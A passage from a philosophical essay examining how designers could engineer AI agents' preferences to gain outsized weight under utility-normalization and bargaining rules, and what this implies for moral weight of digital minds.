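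Scaling utilities by the gain from the default to the best option removes the advantage of agents with nothing to lose. If a human and an agent would gain equally, the rule scales their utilities equally, even if the human could also suffer terribly. But the rule now favours agents that have little to gain and much to lose.

Suppose the default is to keep an existing car park. A developer builds an agent that assigns a utility of 0.99 to this plan, 1 to the same car park with a new surface, and 0 to everything else. The agent would gain only 0.01 by taking control. The rule divides its utilities by that gain, so its stake in keeping the car park is 0.99/0.01 = 99. A resident with evenly spaced utilities and a default in the middle of her range would gain 0.5 by taking control, so an ordinary dispute over 0.1 of utility gives her a stake of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. It would take 495 such residents to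 tie with the agent. The design would be less useful to a developer who wanted to replace the default, because the rule mainly strengthens resistance to change.

A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggests a different reference point, the favourite policy of a randomly chosen theory. For agents, this means dividing each agent's utilities by what it would gain from deciding alone instead of letting a random member decide. The possibility of torture then widens the residents' scale only if torture is some member's favourite option, and duplicating an option has no effect.

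This scale depends on who else is in the group. Suppose 100 residents share one favourite plan with a park, and 70 copies of an agent want only one particular plan with a car park, which residents rate 0.1 lower. A random member would choose the car park with a probability of 70/170, so each resident would gain 0.1 × 70/170 by deciding alone instead. Dividing the 0.1 by this gain gives each resident a stake of 2.43. By the same calculation, each copy's stake is 170/100 = 1.7. The residents win with a total stake of 243 to the copies' 119, a ratio of 100² to 70². Each bloc's weight relative to the other grows with the square of its size, because members who agree with many others would gain less from deciding alone. This rewards copying more than simple addition does.

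The developer can also weaken the residents by adding a single agent whose favourite plan involves both torture and a car park. Suppose residents rate this plan 10 below their favourite, a hundred times the gap between the park and the car park. The slight chance that the new agent would decide gives residents much more to gain from deciding alone, so each resident's stake in the car park drops to about 1. The copies now win by 119 to 101, even though the torture plan has no chance of winning.

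### Bargaining

Bargaining theory starts from a disagreement point, which is what each party gets if talks fail. The Nash solution chooses the outcome that maximizes the product of everyone's gains over that point,

(*u*₁(*x*) − *d*₁)(*u*₂(*x*) − *d*₂) … (*u*ₙ(*x*) − *d*ₙ),

where *d*ᵢ is agent *i*'s utility under disagreement. Multiplying one agent's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the units cancel without a separate normalization. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution instead looks at the most that each party could gain over disagreement and, for two parties, gives both the same fraction of it, as large as possible.

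Both rules do much better than relative utilitarianism against the companion with a satiation point. The table shows the companion's share of the server when it faces one human and each would get nothing if they failed to agree.

| Human's utility | Companion's utility | Relative utilitarianism | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to share | Sated at 0.99 | 99% | 50% | 50% |
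| Square root of share | Proportional to share | 75% | 67% | 62% |
| Square root of share | Sated at 0.83 | 83% | 67% | 55% |

Under the two bargaining solutions, the companion gains nothing from satiation, but it does gain from being more willing to take risks. A square-root utility makes the human cautious, so she concedes more to avoid ending up with nothing. Kıbrıs reports that, in two-party bargaining under either solution, an agent benefits when its opponent becomes more risk-averse. If everyone already knows how the parties rank sure outcomes, an agent under the Nash solution always does best to declare the least cautious version of its preferences. When all agents do this while dividing a single good, they get equal shares, as in Sobel's contest.

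A designer can also gain by building an agent that undervalues a compromise. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply the Nash solution to moral theories and consider three options worth (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) to two parties. With equal weights and a disagreement point of (0, 0), the solution is the compromise. If a designer with the first party's preferences builds an agent that rates the compromise at 0.31 instead of 0.7, the solution becomes a lottery with a 28 percent chance of the designer's favourite and a 72 percent chance of the compromise. This lottery is worth 0.78 to the designer. If the agent rated the compromise below 0.3, the solution would be an even lottery between the two extremes, worth only 0.5 to the designer.

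A designer can gain more by exploiting the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that an outcome is a contender only if no party does worse than under disagreement, and that a party with little to gain from agreement has a stronger position. Suppose the lot stays empty if talks fail, and ten residents rate the park at 1, the car park at 0.4 and the empty lot at 0. If the developer's agent rates the car park at 1, the park at 0.4 and the empty lot at 0, the Nash solution is the park. The developer therefore builds an agent that rates the car park at 1, the empty lot at 0.9 and the park at 0. This agent will accept a lottery between the car park and the park only if the car park has at least a 90 percent chance, and the Nash solution gives it 97 percent. Adding residents never brings that below 90 percent. Under range normalization, the ten residents' combined preference for the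 park over the car park would have outweighed the same agent's opposite preference by six to one.

The new agent has this power because it really would be almost as happy with an empty lot. Armstrong (2013), in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, points out that liars can still exploit a default calculated from everyone's preferences. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider using each party's worst outcome, or the result of random dictatorship, as the disagreement point. Using the worst outcome would remove this agent's veto, but its designer could then shape its preferences over the compromise options instead. Random dictatorship is undefined when a party has several favourites that the others don't rate equally, as the car park agent does.

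Copying an agent increases its total weight because each copy adds another factor to the product of gains. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a version of this product that raises each theory's gain to the power of the credence in it, so splitting a theory's credence between two identical copies changes nothing. For agents, this works only if the copies must share the original agent's weight.

Shulman and Bostrom consider bargaining because rules that give everyone an equal say ignore power. An agent that could do well alone has little reason to accept a rule that gives it the same weight as an agent with no alternatives. Bargaining weights would suit the more powerful agent better, and Shulman and Bostrom expect them to keep super-beneficiaries from dominating more than their bargaining power allows. But they warn that the approach comes "perilously close to 'might makes right'", and that it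 gives no guidance to parties who want to help the vulnerable regardless of what they could offer in return.

In the server example, if both utilities are proportional to shares and, without an agreement, the companion can secure 60 percent of the computing power and the human gets nothing, the Nash solution gives the companion 80 percent. Its owner can give it that bargaining position without changing its preferences. Now suppose instead that the human can delete the companion if talks fail, and that deletion is ten times as bad for it as having the whole server would be good. If *x* is the companion's share, the product of the gains is (*x* + 10)(1 − *x*), which is highest at *x* = 0, so the companion agrees to receive nothing.

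## What manipulability shows about moral weight

By choosing an agent's preferences, a designer can gain an advantage under every rule examined so far, apart from a few, such as random dictatorship, that give up compromise or unanimity. A town council might put up with this, as councils put up with other flaws in their voting systems. It is a more serious problem for anyone who wants a normalization rule to determine moral weight, which is how much a being's interests count in deciding what ought to be done. The argument against using the rules in this way has two premises and a conclusion:

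1. A normalization rule can give an agent more weight when nothing changes except the pattern of its preferences.
2. A change in the pattern of an agent's preferences need not add anything that matters morally.
3. A normalization rule therefore does not measure moral weight.

### Whether the premises are true

The first premise is a matter of arithmetic, as the resident who lost every preference except the one about blue benches illustrates.

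Such a change can even affect how society weighs two other people. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) notes that normalizing one person's utilities has this effect when people care about one another. Suppose the town can put a bench outside Ana's house or Ben's. Ana's stake in getting it is 0.1 and Ben's is 0.2. Their neighbour Cleo would slightly prefer Ana to have it, but Cleo also wants many things for herself, so her preference adds only 0.01 to Ana's side and Ben gets the bench. If Cleo stops wanting anything else, her preference adds 1, and Ana gets the bench by 1.1 to 0.2, even though her own stake and Ben's are unchanged.

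The second premise is more open to dispute. Silence may matter more to a monk who has given up everything else than to his neighbours, and if so, his extra weight reflects a real difference. But the premise requires only that some changes add nothing of moral importance, and a change in what someone fears is a clearer example. Suppose a resident rates torture 99 below her present life and her best option 1 above it, and nothing else on the list is worse than her present life. She takes a drug that makes her indifferent between torture and her present life but leaves her other preferences unchanged. Her range falls from 100 to 1, so her stake in the park becomes a hundred times as large. Yet she would enjoy the park no more than before and would give up no more time or money for it. She would now risk torture to get it, but only because torture no longer bothers her.

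One could also doubt that the developer's agent has any well-being at stake in the car park. Greaves and Lederman (2016) explain in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* that theories equating well-being with satisfied preferences usually count only preferences about one's own life. Satisfying a wish that leads someone to give to charity, for example, may not benefit the giver. This restriction would exclude an agent that wants a car park it will never use, but not the digital companion that wants computing power for itself.

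Yoshizawa and Kanai discuss a more generous view, on which fulfilling an agent's own projects can be good for it even if it feels nothing. They acknowledge that this is contested, citing Veit's argument that welfare requires sentience. Even on the generous view, the second premise seems safe. An agent with one project has fewer to fulfil than a resident with a hundred, and taking away ninety-nine of the resident's projects wouldn't give the resident a new one.

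The conclusion follows if a measure of moral weight has to stay the same whenever moral weight does. But a measure that fails this test can still be a useful guide. From 1696, England taxed houses by their number of windows, because richer people tended to have more of them. Some owners bricked up windows and paid less tax, although they were no poorer. The number of windows had been a fair guide to wealth until the tax gave people a reason to change it. Normalized stakes may also be a fair guide among humans, who share most of their fears and hopes. Normalized stakes are least reliable for agents whose makers chose their fears and hopes.

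### Engineering pleasure and engineering a scale

Designers can engineer pleasure as well as preferences. Shulman and Bostrom give an evolutionary reason to expect that human pleasures are far below the maximum possible intensity. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having more offspring, while no single meal or mating adds nearly as much to its reproductive success per second, so natural selection favored intense pain more than intense pleasure. A designer could build minds whose pleasures are as intense as the worst human torments and don't fade through boredom or tolerance. If a measure of moral weight were discredited because designers could build minds that score very high on it, pleasure would be discredited along with normalized preferences, and probably every other measure too.

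However, the designer of a blissful mind adds pleasure, which hedonists value and which exists whether or not anyone compares the mind with a human. The drug in the torture example gives the resident no more pleasure and satisfies no more of her preferences. Her weight increases only because the rule divides her utilities by a smaller number.

This answer depends on one's view of well-being. If well-being were a person's position within her own range, shrinking that range could change how well off she was. Someone who holds this view can reject the second premise, and Daniel Hausman has argued that anyone who equates well-being with preference satisfaction is committed to the view.

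An agent with finer senses is a harder case because its designer adds something real, although Ng's view implies that it matters only when the agent also feels more.

### Claims that someone created on purpose

Parents may have a child so that somebody will inherit the farm, or to qualify for a larger flat. The child's hunger counts in full regardless of their reasons. A designed agent could likewise have real interests, whatever its maker was trying to achieve.

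This is correct, but it doesn't contradict either premise, since neither is about where the preferences came from. The heating controller gets the same inflated weight even though nobody built it to win a dispute. Deliberate design just makes it easy to produce cases in which an agent's weight doesn't match its interests.

A real claim can still have limited force. In 1981, the philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined a man named Louis, who lives in a society that tries to make everyone equally well off. Louis deliberately acquires an expensive taste, such as one for fine wine, and may really be less satisfied than his neighbours unless he gets more money than they do. Dworkin argued that they don't owe him the difference, because people should bear the cost of their own tastes. The companion that is satisfied only with 99 percent of a server resembles Louis, except that its owner chose the taste.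 If people should bear the cost of a taste because they are responsible for it, the owner should bear this one, and the companion has a better case than Louis.

### Whether incentives matter to a moral criterion

Another reply is that manipulability is a problem for institutions and has no bearing on a moral criterion. Someone who thinks satisfied preferences are good in themselves needs to work out what about preferences has value. Whether a developer could exploit the answer is a practical matter. Similarly, a hungry person has a stronger claim to food than someone who has just eaten, even if a food bank that follows this principle tempts a few people to skip meals.

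The argument from manipulability does not rely on bad incentives, which alone wouldn't refute a moral criterion. Skipping a meal makes a person hungrier, but the resident's need for the park doesn't grow when she stops dreading torture. The second premise would be just as plausible if nobody ever built an agent to exploit the criterion.

Incentives do matter to people who add up preferences as a compromise between different values. They have to consider how others will respond to the compromise, because the residents may refuse to adopt a rule that rewards the developer for building agents.

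Finally, one could accept the result. If the case for a rule is good enough, an agent's enormous influence may be a surprising discovery about what matters rather than a sign that the rule is wrong. But the rules disagree about which agents have this influence. An agent that favours one option in a thousand counts the same as a human in a full-range dispute under range normalization but 250 times as much under median-deviation normalization. At most one of these results can be a discovery, and the axioms don't settle which, because people who find the result incredible have a reason to doubt the axioms.

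### How much damage manipulability does to each purpose

Manipulability does the most damage to one of the three purposes that Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord consider for a rule, which is to measure how strong different agents' preferences really are. They disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how moral theories really compare, and the same doubt applies to agents. It would be a strange coincidence if the true strengths of everyone's preferences always gave everyone equal influence, especially when a designer can change an agent's preferences at will.

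They mention that some evidence could override a rule, such as agreement among all the theories about how much is at stake in an uncontroversial decision. For agents, a toothache that hurts two of them equally could serve the same purpose. But the choice of such a fixed point can determine every other comparison. They consider average utilitarianism, which values average well-being, and total utilitarianism, which values the sum. If the two theories agree about the stakes in worlds with one inhabitant, total utilitarianism controls almost every real decision that affects the size of the population. If they agree instead about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ inhabitants, average utilitarianism does. A designer could also exploit a fixed point. If every toothache counted as 1, an agent that hardly minded toothaches could value a car park at a thousand of them. The comparison would be sound only if a toothache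 hurt the agent as much as it hurts a human.

A rule meant to limit influence for the sake of fairness does not have to measure the true strengths of preferences. Manipulability still counts against such a rule, because it lets a designed agent dominate the disputes its maker cares about, which is the kind of unfairness the rule was supposed to prevent. The damage is less severe than it would be for a measure of true strengths, because a fairness rule can take account of who built an agent and why. A measure of true strengths has to treat two equally strong preferences the same wherever they came from.

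Even if there is no fact about whose preference is stronger, people can have good reasons to choose a common scale. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, compares the problem to translation. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that everything speakers do is compatible with several conflicting translations of their language, yet translators manage because established conventions settle which translation to use. List suggests that moral judgments could similarly settle comparisons of utility, by giving certain states a fixed significance for everyone. A convention that links utility to something observable could also settle them.

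Such conventions work best among beings who are alike. People might agree that relief from hunger counts the same for each of them, but a digital mind may never be hungry, and a designer can give it whatever observable signs the convention rewards. The residents could add a clause about new members to their agreement, so manipulability is a reason to renegotiate the terms but does not prove that agreement is impossible. However, future agents have no part in the negotiation, and the residents could easily agree on a clause that ignores those agents' interests.

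### The thermostat and the missing feelings

Shulman and Bostrom object that equal-say rules ignore psychological complexity, so a digital thermostat may get as much weight as a complex mind. They also object that the rules give no role to what they call "emotional gloss", or to the other signs people ordinarily use to judge how strongly someone wants something. Neither objection depends on manipulation, but together they explain why manipulation is so easy. If weight depends only on the structure of an agent's preferences, a designer can leave out everything else without reducing the agent's weight.

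Range normalization treats a thermostat's move from the wrong temperature to the right one as equal to a human's move from her worst option to her best. Grilo (2026), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, raises the same objection with a bacterium. In the discussion that follows, David Mathers answers that this happens only if bacteria have preferences in a morally relevant sense. Grilo doubts that there could be a sharp line between having no moral value and having some. Mathers compares this reasoning to the paradox in which one grain of sand is not a heap, adding a grain never makes a heap, and so a million grains are not a heap either. Since the paradox must go wrong somewhere, Mathers thinks we shouldn't rely on a similar principle in ethics.

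Mathers is probably right that a vague boundary is no reason to give everything some moral value. But range normalization has a worse problem than a vague boundary, because it gives a being that only just qualifies as having preferences as much weight as a human, when one might have expected it to get very little.

Sevilla (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence*, illustrates the objection about feelings. John and another man each have the option he would choose over all others, but John is depressed and the other man is happy. Range normalization counts them as equally well off. Sevilla points out that people who adopted the rule to compare choices without needing to know what goes on in anyone's mind cannot reply that nobody could be depressed with the thing he most prefers.

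Several philosophers think we can avoid this problem by distinguishing desires from preferences. A preference relates two options, while a desire is for one thing and may have a strength of its own. Pruss (2025) holds that desires can be compared across agents but preferences can't, and Barrett (2019), in *Interpersonal comparisons with preferences and desires*, also regards the distinction as the key to comparing people. Robert Williams holds that felt pleasure and pain partly determine how strongly someone desires something. On this kind of view, an agent that longs for blue benches can have a stronger desire than one that barely prefers them, even if both accept exactly the same gambles. Removing an agent's other concerns would not strengthen the remaining desire.

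Greaves and Lederman call this approach "primitivist" because it treats strength of desire as a basic fact. They contrast it with "structuralist" approaches, including normalization, which derive comparisons from the structure of each agent's preferences. They think primitivism is at least as promising, but say its foundations need much more work. Primitivism fits the ordinary remark that one child wants an extra scoop of ice cream more than another does. It offers less help with a machine, since people judge the children's desires by faces and voices they have learned to read.

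### Hausman's argument against preference satisfaction

In 1995, Hausman drew the more radical conclusion that well-being cannot consist in satisfied preferences. He argues that if it did, the only correct way to compare two people's well-being would be the zero-one rule (another name for range normalization). Because that rule gives morally unacceptable results, and almost every moral theory needs acceptable comparisons, he rejects this view of well-being. Grilo published a summary of the argument by the language model Claude, which Hausman called accurate.

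Hausman's argument that only the zero-one rule is correct rests on the view that well-being is the satisfaction of preferences, not on fairness. Suppose Jill and Ira are each in the worst situation on their own rankings. Neither has any preferences satisfied, so Hausman sees nothing that one could have less of than the other. If someone insists that Jill is worse off, Hausman asks us to imagine that her preferences change to match Ira's while she remains in the worst situation on her own ranking. Her preferences would be as unsatisfied as before, so on this view her welfare would not change. But she would now have the same preferences as Ira, satisfied to the same degree, so her welfare would also have to rise to match his, which is a contradiction.

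A critic could answer that this argument assumes what it is supposed to prove. Anyone who thinks one person's bottom can be lower than another's will deny that Jill's welfare stays the same when her preferences change. Hausman replies that "lower" must then refer to something besides preference satisfaction, such as how she feels. He is answering James Griffin, who objected that people don't all reach the same peaks and valleys.

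The summary draws an analogy with chemists who can't compare their thermometers, and so score each liquid 0 at its freezing point and 1 at its boiling point. In a room at 20 degrees Celsius, water scores 0.2. Ethanol, which freezes at about −114 degrees and boils at about 78, scores 0.7, although both liquids are at the same temperature. Hausman agrees that the scores are a bad measure of heat, and says that the chemists need a better concept. Similarly, he takes the odd results of the zero-one rule as evidence that well-being is something other than satisfied preferences.

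In Hausman's version, the scale covers everything a person has thought of, whether or not it could happen. Suppose a woman's life is halfway between the worst and best lives she has ever imagined. She then reads a novel about a life so good that it doubles the distance from worst to best. Her life is now a quarter of the way up the scale, so by this rule she is half as well off as before, and her stake in every ordinary dispute has halved. A designer could therefore increase an agent's weight, without changing its preferences among familiar options, by making it unable to imagine anything much better or worse than those.

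Hausman also discusses John Rawls's worry that the rule would favour teaching people simple desires that are easy to satisfy. Hausman thinks this worry is another reason to give up the preference view, rather than a fault in the rule. Designed agents make the worry more pressing, since a builder can install simple desires directly.

Weintraub (1996), in *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, disputes Hausman's arguments that the zero-one rule is the only possible rule, but does not discuss whether the rule is unfair. The paper also disputes the principle that a conception of well-being must allow ethically acceptable comparisons. Weintraub argues that this principle, if correct, can be used against other plausible conceptions of the good. One can see how it might count against hedonism. If comparing pleasures means giving everything to an engineered mind in constant bliss,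 many people would find the comparison unacceptable.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord also reject the claim that the zero-one rule is the only possible rule, citing their own alternatives. But variance normalization equalizes a kind of influence, whereas Hausman is asking how fully someone's preferences are satisfied. He had already dismissed one of Sen's alternatives because it failed to track this degree of satisfaction.

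Hausman's argument helps show where people disagree about manipulability. Those who accept both the preference view and the zero-one rule can reject the second premise, because they think only an agent's position on its own scale matters. They must then also accept that a thermostat's gain equals a human's. Everyone else has a reason to look for information that the rules leave out.

### Adding feelings or complexity

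A town could multiply each agent's stake by how intensely it feels about the dispute. The developer's agent would then get no weight if it felt nothing. But if it felt a tenth as intensely as a resident, it would still tie with her, because its stake is ten times as large. These multipliers also require the town to compare intensities of feeling across agents. If it can do that, it can add the intensities directly without normalizing, and multiplying them by the stakes only brings back the distortion.

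Designers could make agents that feel more, which at least hedonists would consider a real change in what matters. They could also make agents that only appear to feel more. Sevilla proposes comparing people's attitudes by the corresponding brain states. This may help with two humans, but a machine has no brain states of the same type, so someone would have to decide which of its states correspond. If there are agents whose projects matter although they have no feelings, a rule based on feeling could wrong them. It might also give less weight to humans whose feelings are muted by illness or medication.

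Weighting interests by psychological complexity would deal with the thermostat more directly. Shelly Kagan, whom Shulman and Bostrom cite, holds that the weight of an interest should depend on its owner's moral status, which depends on psychological capacities. A thermostat's interest in 20 degrees might then get almost no weight, however large its stake. But if the whole mind counts, a designer can raise an agent's weight by adding capacities that have nothing to do with the dispute, such as a vast visual system for an agent that cares only about the car park. Shulman and Bostrom observe that much of the human cortex processes detailed images, yet blind people appear to be just as aware as sighted people and to have the same moral status.

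How a mind's weight depends on its size also affects what designers build. Suppose weight is proportional to the square root of size. A designer with the resources for one mind could instead build a thousand minds of a thousandth the size, with a combined weight of 1,000 × √(1/1,000), or about 32 times as much. If weight is proportional to the square of size, merging a thousand equal minds into one multiplies their combined weight by a thousand. Designers gain no weight by either splitting or merging minds only if weight is strictly proportional to size. If all minds above a threshold size counted equally, designers would have an incentive to build minds that barely pass it.

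A complexity rule could also wrong infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities, who might count for less than a machine built with unnecessary complexity. A threshold low enough to include them would probably also include many simple machines.

### Discounting preferences that someone installed

Another option is to give less weight to preferences that someone installed to gain influence. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) supports a similar approach for humans whose desires AI systems have shaped, for instance by learning which emotions keep them using a platform. It distinguishes satisfying an induced preference from the flourishing that comes with informed, revisable commitments people endorse on reflection.

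A designer can meet much of this standard by telling the agent how it came to want a car park and making it approve of that origin. Openness to revision is harder to satisfy, but a designer could make the agent able to change its mind while ensuring that no argument it is likely to hear would persuade it. Many people hold their religious or moral convictions in much the same way, often because their parents brought them up to. A discount strict enough to apply to the agent's preference might also apply to these convictions.

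The discount also lacks a clear baseline. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it is wrong in itself to engineer a new mind's preferences in detail. Many people would object to genetic changes that instil specific dispositions in a human child, even if they accept education that aims at the same result. But Shulman and Bostrom note that programmers may have no default to leave in place, since they have to train a machine on one objective or another. The developer's agent may then have no natural preferences for a town to restore. Shulman and Bostrom add that an engineered human might have deeper inclinations that conflict with the installed ones, whereas a digital mind might have none.

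A discount based on the maker's motive would treat identical agents differently. Suppose two artificial companions function identically and have the same experiences, but one owner wanted company and the other wanted to influence a vote. Giving the second companion less moral weight would violate Shulman and Bostrom's principle that origins don't affect moral status. Reducing only its political power might not violate the principle, but the companion would still be disadvantaged because of its owner's plan. A developer could also evade the discount by buying a ready-made agent from a manufacturer that built it without the vote in mind.

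### Deciding before the agent exists

The town might try to fix an agent's weight before anyone creates it, so that the designer couldn't increase it afterwards. A simple multiplier can't do this, because it has no effect until it multiplies a utility function, and the unit of the agent's future utility function is arbitrary. The town can instead set a limit on the agent's stake in advance. If no created agent may have a stake above 0.1, the developer's agent counts as one resident in an ordinary dispute. But the same limit applies when the town votes on whether to delete a digital companion that values its survival above everything else. Two residents who find the companion mildly annoying, with stakes of 0.1 each, could outvote it.

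The most important decision may be whether to create the agent at all. Shulman and Bostrom mention Nicholas Agar's argument that humans have a reason not to create beings whose claims would override their own. Some philosophers also think we owe something only to people who already exist, so nobody has a duty to create such beings. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a strict version of this view would imply that we have no moral reason to reduce the effects of climate change on future generations. They also note that the view does not remove our obligations to such beings once they exist.

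Normalization can't show whether creating an agent would be good either. Pruss points out that if it is good to add people whose desires are satisfied on the whole, and bad to add people whose desires are frustrated, there must be a zero point between the two. Preferences alone don't fix that point, since the zero of a utility function is arbitrary, so each normalization rule has to choose one. Range normalization puts the zero at the agent's worst option, which would make almost every life worth creating, while variance normalization puts it at the average.

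### Charging the creator

Holding the creator responsible for the agent's extra weight would leave the agent's claim intact. It also fits the point about Louis, since the burden would fall on the person who chose the expensive taste. Taking away the developer's voting power would not be enough, because the developer has a stake of only 0.1 in the car park, while the agent's stake exceeds a typical resident's by 0.9. The town would have to charge the developer money, for example by requiring compensation for residents who lose the park.

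The charge would discourage poor developers more than rich ones, who might treat it as the price of a car park. A developer could also avoid it by setting up a company that owns the agent and has no other assets. Residents might still feel wronged, because many people think a majority shouldn't have to sell its park. A general principle of charging creators for demanding offspring would be cruel if it applied to the parents of disabled children. The town could limit the charge to people who create demanding agents on purpose, but it would have to prove their intent, and the manufacturer of the heating controller would pay nothing.

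If the thing at stake can be divided, people may not need to agree on exact moral weights. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99 percent and humans 0.01 percent. For someone who wants to maximize total well-being, the last policy is about 99.99 percent as good as the best option. Ordinary humans might also find it more than 90 percent as desirable as having everything, because they expect digital minds to create astronomical wealth. Such a compromise would protect humans if the machines' moral weight were overestimated, and protect the machines if it were underestimated. It is less useful for choices that can't be divided, such as how a town should use its only empty lot or whether it should delete an artificial companion.
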